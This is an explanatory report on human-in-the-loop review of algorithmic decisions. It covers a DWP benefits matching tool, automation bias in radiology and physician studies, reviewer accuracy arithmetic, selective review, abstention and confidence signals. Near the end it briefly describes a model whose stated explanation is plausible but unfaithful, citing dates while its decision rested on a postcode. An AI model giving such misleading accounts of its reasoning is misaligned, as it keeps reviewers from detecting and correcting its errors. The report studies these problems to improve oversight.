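# Human-in-the-loop intervention in algorithmic decisions: designing explanation, friction and override

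## What human-in-the-loop review is and why people defer to models

In human-in-the-loop review, a person can accept, change or reject a model's output before or soon after it takes effect. Organisations use it when a model is useful but makes mistakes, and they assume that the person will notice and correct the mistakes. Psychologists tested that assumption in flight simulators in the 1990s. Results have been mixed, so the design of the review step matters a good deal.

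Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses human-in-the-loop review for online claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. Applicants describe their condition in a free-text box. According to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a transparency record from February 2025, a language model now makes the first attempt at matching that description to a code on the department's own list of conditions. It converts the text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, compares them with the conditions on the list and returns the closest match. Other software registers the claim under that code. An agent then reviews the case, corrects the code if it is wrong and decides whether to award the benefit.

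The agent is the *reviewer*, the person who sees the output and may act on it. The claimant is the *affected person*, the person the decision is about. Replacing the model's code with a different one is an *override*.

An earlier version of the tool compared spellings, so it matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure, and it got only 35% of conditions right. The language model got 87% right on 360 real entries, and DWP put the later monthly average at 91.4%. Agents who used to correct about two matches in three now have to find the one in twelve that is wrong. DWP listed the possibility that human review "is not meaningful" as one of the tool's risks. It responded by training staff not to simply accept the result and by putting a task on the agent's screen to check the code. It published no figure for how many wrong matches agents correct, and a planned check of a sample of live matches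 had still not been done because operations staff seemed content with the tool's accuracy.

Two rates would fill that gap. The *correct acceptance rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. An organisation can measure the catch rate with *seeded errors*, known wrong outputs that it places among real cases. If the model is right with probability *p*, the correct acceptance rate is *A* and the catch rate is *C*, then the accuracy of the final codes is

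*p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

as long as a reviewer who rejects a right code always ends up with a wrong one. An agent who approves everything has *A* = 100% and *C* = 0, and adds nothing to the model. Now suppose that an agent mistakenly changes 5% of the right codes. With a model that is right 87% of the time, this agent must catch about a third of the wrong codes just to break even. At 91.4% the agent must catch more than half. A better model makes it harder for a reviewer to be worth having.

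*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, *underreliance* is rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* is accepting the right outputs and overriding the wrong ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. They note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a hurried agent may accept the matching tool's code despite distrusting it. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without examining them well enough to detect errors, and an observer can easily mistake it for review.

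### Who decides, and about whom

The benefits agent is a professional making a decision about someone else. Such reviewers usually know the field and have access to more evidence than the model did, but they have a caseload to work through, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on another person.

A user deciding for themselves is in a different position. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a career move bears the consequences and can ignore the answer, but may know too little to judge it, and no colleague or supervisor checks it afterwards. Personal choices may also have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this makes overreliance harder to detect, and possibly more consequential, than in medicine or programming, where someone can check the result against a standard.

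The affected person gets involved last, after a decision has been made. A claimant who disagrees with DWP about Employment and Support Allowance can use the ordinary appeals process, but must first suspect an error. When DWP disclosed the matching tool, Shelley Hopkinson of the charity Turn2us told The Independent, in *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, that people need to understand how such systems work and have "clear routes to challenge mistakes".

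Designers also choose how much the reviewer should see. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the risk of fraud when a new claimant asks for an early payment. The software refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them. It does not show the official a risk rating or indicate that a model produced the referral, and it mixes in control cases that the model did not select. An official who doesn't know what the model predicted cannot defer to it. The official also cannot learn anything from the prediction, so withholding it would defeat the purpose of the medical matching tool.

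### Education, control and friction

A *moment of education* is a point where a product shows the user how the model works, how reliable it is or why it gave a particular output. The line under ChatGPT's input box that encourages people to verify information is a very small example. A *moment of control* is a point where the user can change, reject, stop or reverse what the model does, as when the benefits agent replaces a code. Neither phrase names an established method. Users need both kinds of moment, because someone who can change outputs but doesn't know when they are likely to be wrong will change the wrong ones, or none.

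Both also take the user's time, whereas interface designers normally try to remove *friction*. Designers sometimes add it back on purpose, as a step, delay or question that keeps a user from proceeding automatically. Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021) give the reason in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*. Practice turns a task that once needed thought into a routine, and an interface optimised for ease speeds this up, until people act in ways that do not fit their own goals. Twitter, for instance, asked users who were about to share a link they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. In a field trial that Gould and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues put a countdown between a user clicking Facebook's "post" button and the post appearing. The countdown prevented accidental posts. Some participants liked it and others found it irritating.

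In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) make a similar case against the behavioural scientist's standard advice to "make it easy". In their example, Amazon's one-click purchase removes a pause that would have stopped some impulsive buying. They distinguish four uses of friction: restraining impulses, interrupting autopilot, prompting people to act, and giving up some efficiency to make room for exploration. Interrupting autopilot fits a reviewer best, because an agent on the two-hundredth claim of the week struggles more with habit than with temptation. They use the model to classify examples, but do not measure whether any of the products they list changed users' decisions.

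Friction also becomes less effective as people get used to it. They learn to click through security warnings until the click becomes part of the task. Delays have another problem. Gould and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe how people respond to lockouts, which temporarily block the user to encourage checking. People hardly notice a very short lockout, and they start doing something else during a long one. Unlike a delay, *cognitive forcing* requires the user to reason at the time of decision, for example by giving an answer before seeing the model's.

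### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when an agent approves the code for renal failure on a claim about fatigue. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A reviewer can make an error of omission without accepting any recommendation, so it will not show up in a log of accepted and rejected outputs.

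Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000), so the result is weak evidence about trained pilots. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent example of omission, this time among professionals. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and its organisers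 had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

People can also rely on algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that this finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though it is often cited as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. The same reviewer may therefore show both tendencies, following a tool for months while its errors go unnoticed, then rejecting its good advice after one obvious mistake.

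Aversion gives designers a reason to offer control besides correcting errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Greater use helps only when the algorithm is better than its user, and people's greater willingness to use an algorithm is not evidence that their changes improve its output.

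### An experiment with 27 radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how strongly wrong suggestions can influence radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for classifying breast-imaging findings. Each image appeared with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the last 40, 12 were wrong.

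| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected. Even the very experienced readers corrected fewer than half, and Dratsch said this surprised him (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Radiological Society of North America press release, 2023). Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

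The column before it shows the correct acceptance rate, which gets less attention. Readers in every group rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions, so they relied too little on some suggestions and too much on others within the same session. If those rates hold for the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the very experienced readers rated about 71% of the 40 correctly and the inexperienced about 62%, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion.

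These figures show that radiologists are susceptible, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. The study had no comparison group of radiologists reading without AI, the news site Diagnostic Imaging reported, so it is unknown how many of the 12 cases the readers would have got wrong unaided. Sánchez adds that the readings affected no patients and that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It isn't clear how a realistic error rate would change the result, because readers would see fewer wrong suggestions but might be less prepared for them.

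### Why people defer

People defer to models partly because deferring is often sensible. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as a judgement that depends on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. People can misjudge each of these. Language models produce false statements in the same fluent and confident prose as true ones, which leads people to overestimate how likely the model is to be right. Lawyers have filed a court brief that cited six nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model.

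Checking also takes effort, and how much depends on the task. A doctor can check a region that software has marked on an image by looking at it again, but checking a model's full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why, in a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on written cases (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the physicians may equally have dismissed good advice.

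A record of success makes checking seem less worthwhile. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his experiments, systems that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later went wrong, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He warns policymakers against confusing "human presence with human judgment".

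Workload also affects how much people defer to models. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that, at the same hearing, Representative Nikki Budzinski said the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and routinely punished staff who missed production standards. If she is right, an examiner who stops to question an output risks being punished for falling behind.

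People also defer to human experts. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it implies one cause, too much dependence on the tool, when several different mechanisms can produce the same missed error. They argue that using the word leads organisations to choose more training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. DWP likewise offered training and an extra on-screen check for its benefits agents.

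## Deciding which decisions a person should review

Before choosing which decisions a person should review, a designer must decide what the review is for. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, describe two possible aims: the person and the model together should do better than the model alone, or they should do no worse than the person would without the model. A design can meet one aim and fail the other. In their experiment, physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system that gradually broke down. While the system worked well, the physicians using it did no better than the system alone, and once it had deteriorated, they did worse than they would have without it.

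The right comparison for human review depends on what the organisation could do instead. If it could let the model decide by itself, reviewers are worth their cost only if they improve on the model's decisions. A benefits office that pays agents to check a matching tool, for example, wants to know whether their checks improve the matches. If legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out letting the model decide alone, the useful comparison is with an unassisted person, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis therefore wants to know whether the software helps the doctor.

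### When a reviewer improves on the model

The accuracy formula from the DWP example is simplest to use for a decision with only two possible answers, such as approve or decline, because overriding a wrong output then always gives the right one. With *a* for the model's accuracy, *h* for the correct acceptance rate and *c* for the catch rate, accuracy after review is

*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

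The model alone scores *a*. Subtracting that from the expression above shows that review beats the model only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *h*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer fixes an error. The right side is the share in which the reviewer overturns a right output and creates one. Here is what that means for 1,000 cases:

| Model accuracy (*a*) | Correct acceptance rate (*h*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net change in right decisions |
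|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 40% | 40 | 27 | +13 |
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| 95% | 97% | 40% | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 |

The reviewers in the first two rows catch the same errors, but the second rejects slightly more correct outputs. That is enough to make the review harmful, because a model with 90% accuracy produces nine correct outputs for every wrong one. The third row pairs the first reviewer with a more accurate model. To break even, this reviewer must catch 27% of errors when the model is 90% accurate and 57% when it is 95% accurate. At 99%, no catch rate is high enough, because the reviewer would introduce about 30 errors per 1,000 cases and the model would have made only 10.

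A correct acceptance rate of 97% is also generous. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions.

The same arithmetic shows that review can achieve one of the two aims and fail at the other. Suppose an unassisted person would get 85% of these cases right. The reviewer in the second row ends up at 89.5%, which is better than the unassisted person but worse than the model. Now suppose the model's accuracy falls to 60% and the first reviewer keeps the same two rates. Accuracy after review is then 74.2%, which is far better than the model but worse than the unassisted person. An organisation that tracked only one of the two comparisons could think that review was working in either situation.

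### When one kind of mistake costs more

The net change in correct decisions counts all errors equally, but errors usually differ in how much harm they do. In disease screening, for example, a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm.

The second reviewer, who fixes 40 errors but creates 45, could still reduce harm. Suppose the 40 fixed errors are 30 missed cases and 10 false alarms, and the 45 new errors are 5 missed cases and 40 false alarms. Review then leaves 25 fewer missed cases and 30 more false alarms. If one missed case does as much harm as ten false alarms, the reviewer has prevented harm equal to 220 false alarms while lowering accuracy. Conversely, a reviewer who raises accuracy by dismissing many false alarms can do net harm by also dismissing a few real cases.

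Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, express the same idea as a decision rule. A radiologist should recommend follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the radiologist should recommend follow-up when the odds exceed one to ten, a probability of about 9%.

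A designer can apply that rule directly to the model by having it flag every case above 9% instead of 50%. This takes none of the reviewers' time, so it makes sense to do it first. Otherwise reviewers may get credit for correcting errors that a better threshold would have prevented.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Many models produce a confidence score with each output. In *selective review*, the system acts on the outputs with high scores and sends the rest to a person.

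Suppose the 200 cases with the lowest model confidence, out of 1,000, contain 60 of the model's 100 errors. If the first reviewer sees only those 200, they fix 24 errors and create about 4, for a net gain of about 20 correct decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 cases gained only 13, because in the other 800 the reviewer would fix 16 errors and create about 23. The second reviewer's result improves more, from a net loss of 5 to a net gain of 17.

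Selective review also gives reviewers more time for each case. Two reviewers working eight hours each have 960 minutes between them, which allows under a minute per case for 1,000 cases or 4.8 minutes per case for 200. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. At that pace, two reviewers would get through about 344 patients in their combined 960 minutes.

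The example assumes that reviewers perform equally well on easy and hard cases, which may not be true. A blurred image that is hard for the model may be hard for a person too, which would lower the catch rate. But a reviewer with almost five minutes per case may catch more errors, and one who finds errors in three outputs out of ten has more reason to stay alert than one who finds them in one out of ten.

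Selective review also leaves 40 errors in the 800 cases that nobody looks at, and the people affected by those errors get no human check before the decision.

### When the confidence score is unreliable

All of this depends on the errors being concentrated among the low scores. If the scores were unrelated to whether the model was right, the 200 cases would contain only about 20 errors. Reviewing them would add between two and three correct decisions, and nobody would see the other 80 errors. The result would be even worse if the model tended to be confident when wrong, which might happen with kinds of cases that were rare in its training data.

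To pick the 200 least confident cases for review, the scores only need to rank the cases roughly correctly. But if the system uses a fixed cut-off, such as automating every decision with a score above 95%, the scores have to be *calibrated*, meaning that decisions with a score of 95% are right about 95% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time, the system lets through three times as many errors at that score as its designers expected.

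Calibration can also change after launch as the cases change. One safeguard is to send reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases along with the uncertain ones, much as DWP mixes control cases into its fraud referrals.

Agreement between two parts of a system could replace a confidence score in deciding what a person reviews, but a designer should first check against past cases that it predicts accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed became more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not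 change people's decisions. Agreement may be more informative in other systems.

### What experiments on people and models have found

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations to make experiments with different scoring systems comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

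People working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So on average these combinations met the second aim of review but not the first.

The losses were in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it was based on 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more than the type of task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

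One of the studies they discuss shows both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people used its outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. This explanation fits the figures, but they did not test it. The result is awkward for anyone who plans to add reviewers to a model because it already outperforms people, since reviewers lowered performance most in those cases.

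The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and researchers did not choose the tasks to represent workplaces. Comparing a combination with the better of two measured scores is also slightly harsh, because luck helps determine which score is higher. The overall loss may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis showed no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23 alone.

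In a later update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, select them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

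Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The automated method also leaves some doubt, because the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of its experiments gave the person and the AI different parts of the work, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence (*g* = 0.22). In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. They caution that the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

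### Giving each X-ray to a radiologist or to the model

Agarwal and colleagues studied dividing the work by giving each case either to a person or to a model. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital system. Each radiologist read some X-rays with an AI's predictions and some without. The researchers also independently varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

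The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4% on the researchers' measure.

The average concealed two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes:

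- Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own had 0.88, where 1 is full weight.
- They treated the AI as an independent second opinion. In fact, it had looked at the same X-ray. If a radiologist has already taken account of a shadow on the lung, an AI that responds to the same shadow adds less than a colleague with a separate test result would.

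The first mistake alone would only have wasted some of the benefit, but the second can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct reasoning from the same evidence would have lowered them.

The researchers then calculated the best way to handle each case, given the AI's prediction, the accuracy of each option and the cost of a radiologist's time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely a radiologist with access to the AI. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own assessment properly, many more patients would be better off with both.

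This was calculated from the experimental data, and the study did not test the policy in a hospital. The benchmark was expert consensus, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The calculation also covers only one algorithm and, in the main analysis, two broad categories of finding.

Radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions too readily. The chest radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight overall, but still did worse when they saw some of its predictions. Knowing whether people trust the model too much or too little is therefore not enough for a designer to decide whether to show a prediction.

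### A test of selective review

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a policy of this kind in an experiment. Untrained online participants classified statements as true or false, with GPT-4o estimating the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, the researchers measured how often participants were right when they saw each probability.

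Those measurements give a simple rule. If the model puts the probability that a statement is true at 95%, and its probabilities are calibrated, accepting its answer will be right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the system should decide without them. At a probability of 60%, accepting the model's answer is right 60% of the time, and people who manage 70% should take the case. (The figures for people here are illustrative.)

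In the experiment, people did worse than the model on cases where it was confident. They gave its assessments too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, and they put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the model was confident and send the uncertain ones to people.

The second stage tested five policies on participants, and accuracy under each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. This is useful evidence for selective review in general, because it suggests that people's accuracy at a given level of model confidence stayed about the same when the mix of cases changed. The 1,000-case example relied on that assumption.

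Showing people the model's assessment of the uncertain cases made no detectable difference to accuracy. It did help when the experiment required a person to decide every case, and a signal with only three levels then worked about as well as the exact probability.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, without rerunning the experiment. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. This matches the arithmetic above, in which a better model leaves reviewers with less to add. The estimate may not apply to professionals, who often have information that an online participant doesn't.

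### Models that withhold advice

If uncertain predictions can mislead reviewers, a model could withhold them, which is called *abstention*. The person still sees every case, but only some cases come with a prediction.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when an AI withholds its advice. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a way to pay off debt. For each, they gave an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their mind. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions and displayed a short message saying none was available. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

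| Participants | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as highly skilled (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts became more willing to take advice when they received less of it. The others became slightly less willing, though that drop could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions is the more reliable finding.

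Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of the AI's advice. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, and rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. These figures come from only 182 decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing up one recommendation after another tires experts. The experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, much less than the gap in the table.

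The researchers withheld advice at random, after telling participants that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial, so the experiment does not show that abstention helps a model pick the right cases. All the advice was also correct. A real system would withhold advice on hard cases, and some of its advice would be wrong. Greater willingness to accept advice would then raise the correct acceptance rate but might lower the catch rate.

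The study also relied on participants' own assessment of their expertise. When the researchers instead used how accurate participants were before they saw advice, the pattern disappeared. A designer using abstention with professionals should therefore expect their confidence to affect how they respond, whatever their skill.

### Choosing what to send to a person

The most useful question is whether reviewers have information the model lacks. On a chest X-ray, the same cloudy patch can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, and without one, cancer becomes more likely. The radiologist can read about the cough in the clinical history, but the AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was given only the image.

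Their data also suggest a way to check for this, which is to have people judge past cases that the model scored about the same, without showing them the score. Agarwal and colleagues found that, at every level of the AI's prediction, radiologists gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who did not, so their judgement contained information that the AI's score did not. If reviewers' judgements show no such difference, the organisation has little reason to expect their overrides to help. If they do, it should also ask whether it could give the missing information to the model. Privacy rules and the work of cleaning up medical records can make that difficult.

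The stakes determine how much weight each error gets, and they often differ between approvals and refusals. Wrongly refusing an early benefit payment may leave someone without money for food, while wrongly approving one may lose public money to fraud. A designer can calculate *a*, *h* and *c* separately for approvals and refusals, and may find that review is worth having for only one of them. The system could then approve cases automatically when it is confident and send every proposed refusal to a person. High stakes alone don't justify review, because a reviewer who causes more harm than they prevent does more damage when the stakes are higher.

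Reversibility affects when the review should happen. If an organisation can easily undo a decision and its effects, it can act on the model's output at once and have a person check it soon afterwards. That works for a wrong condition code that nobody has yet relied on. It works less well for a refused payment, because the affected person may have gone a month without the money before it is paid. Leaving correction to appeals is riskier still, since the person has to suspect an error before they can challenge it.

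Volume then limits how much review is possible. A designer can start from the time a proper check takes. If it takes four minutes, two reviewers can handle 240 cases in an eight-hour day, and the designer should set the confidence cut-off to send them about that many. When the number of cases doubles, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or let the model decide more cases alone. If it does neither, each reviewer has two minutes for a four-minute check and may no longer catch errors at the rate that justified the review.

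## Showing users what the model can and cannot do

A reviewer has to judge whether a particular output is wrong, and the model's overall accuracy helps little with that. A benefits agent who knows that DWP's tool matches about 91% of conditions correctly still doesn't know which claims to check again. It is more useful to know where a tool tends to fail. Agents using the older tool, which compared spellings, could have learned to be careful when two conditions had similar names. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, calls the limit beyond which a model makes mistakes its *error boundary*, and argues that people need to know where it lies to work well with the model.

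A product can teach this before people start using the model, alongside each output, or after they have made a decision.

### Training before use

Training usually covers what the model is for and what mistakes it tends to make, often with examples to practise on. Users then have to remember this weeks later and recognise the cases it applies to.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment on how trained users respond to bad advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For a randomly chosen half of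 the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Training had not solved the problem. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases the researchers had altered.

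The course may still have helped. All 44 physicians had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Every group also used ChatGPT, so some of the gap may exist because six good recommendations helped the comparison group, rather than because bad recommendations misled physicians who would otherwise have been right.

A general course can teach physicians that language models invent things, but it can't tell them which of today's six recommendations contains an invention. Training on a specific tool can bring them closer to spotting it, but that training goes out of date. A benefits agent who had learned to watch for similar names would have had to learn new warning signs when DWP replaced the spelling comparison with a language model.

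### Confidence scores and warnings

If the product marks doubtful outputs with a probability, a colour or a short warning, users don't have to remember as much. They can check those outputs closely and accept the others quickly.

A confidence score can help users decide which of a model's answers to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that displayed its confidence. In each set of 50 reviews, the model got 8 wrong, and 7 of those were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. A worker who concentrated on those 25 could catch up to seven errors but would also have to recheck 18 correct answers.

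In the remaining error, the model was confident and wrong, so displaying its score gave workers a reason to let the mistake through. The model's raw confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them with a separate set of reviews before anyone could use them.

Language models often come without a usable confidence score, but a designer can ask other models for their opinion. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, tried this with 72 physicians, all of whom had again had AI training. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two additions:

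- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give them realistic expectations
- an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families

The physicians given the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain for a few seconds of reading, though the interval includes a very small effect.

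The same physicians saw both additions, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could make a physician more careful in general but could not point to a particular error. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, but testing this would require a trial in which separate groups see each addition alone.

The traffic light also depends on the other three models being right. If they share ChatGPT's mistake, the light turns green on a wrong diagnosis, and the physician has more reason to accept it than with no light. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may find it harder to detect errors that a model makes by itself than errors that researchers insert on purpose.

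The share of red lights that are correct also depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark an error. When one in ten is wrong, only 47% do. Physicians who find that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, as people do with security warnings.

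### Do explanations help people notice errors?

A confidence score gives some idea of how likely an error is, but not where to look. An explanation should give the user something to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies the common forms of explanation for language models. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the output. Natural-language explanations give a reason in ordinary prose, and chain-of-thought explanations set out reasoning step by step. In each case, the user is meant to notice when the reason makes no sense.

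Sun also explains why that can go wrong. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that people find it coherent, without being *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a model flags a benefit claim because of the claimant's postcode, but its explanation cites inconsistent dates. A reviewer who checks the dates and finds them slightly odd will feel reassured and not learn about the postcode.

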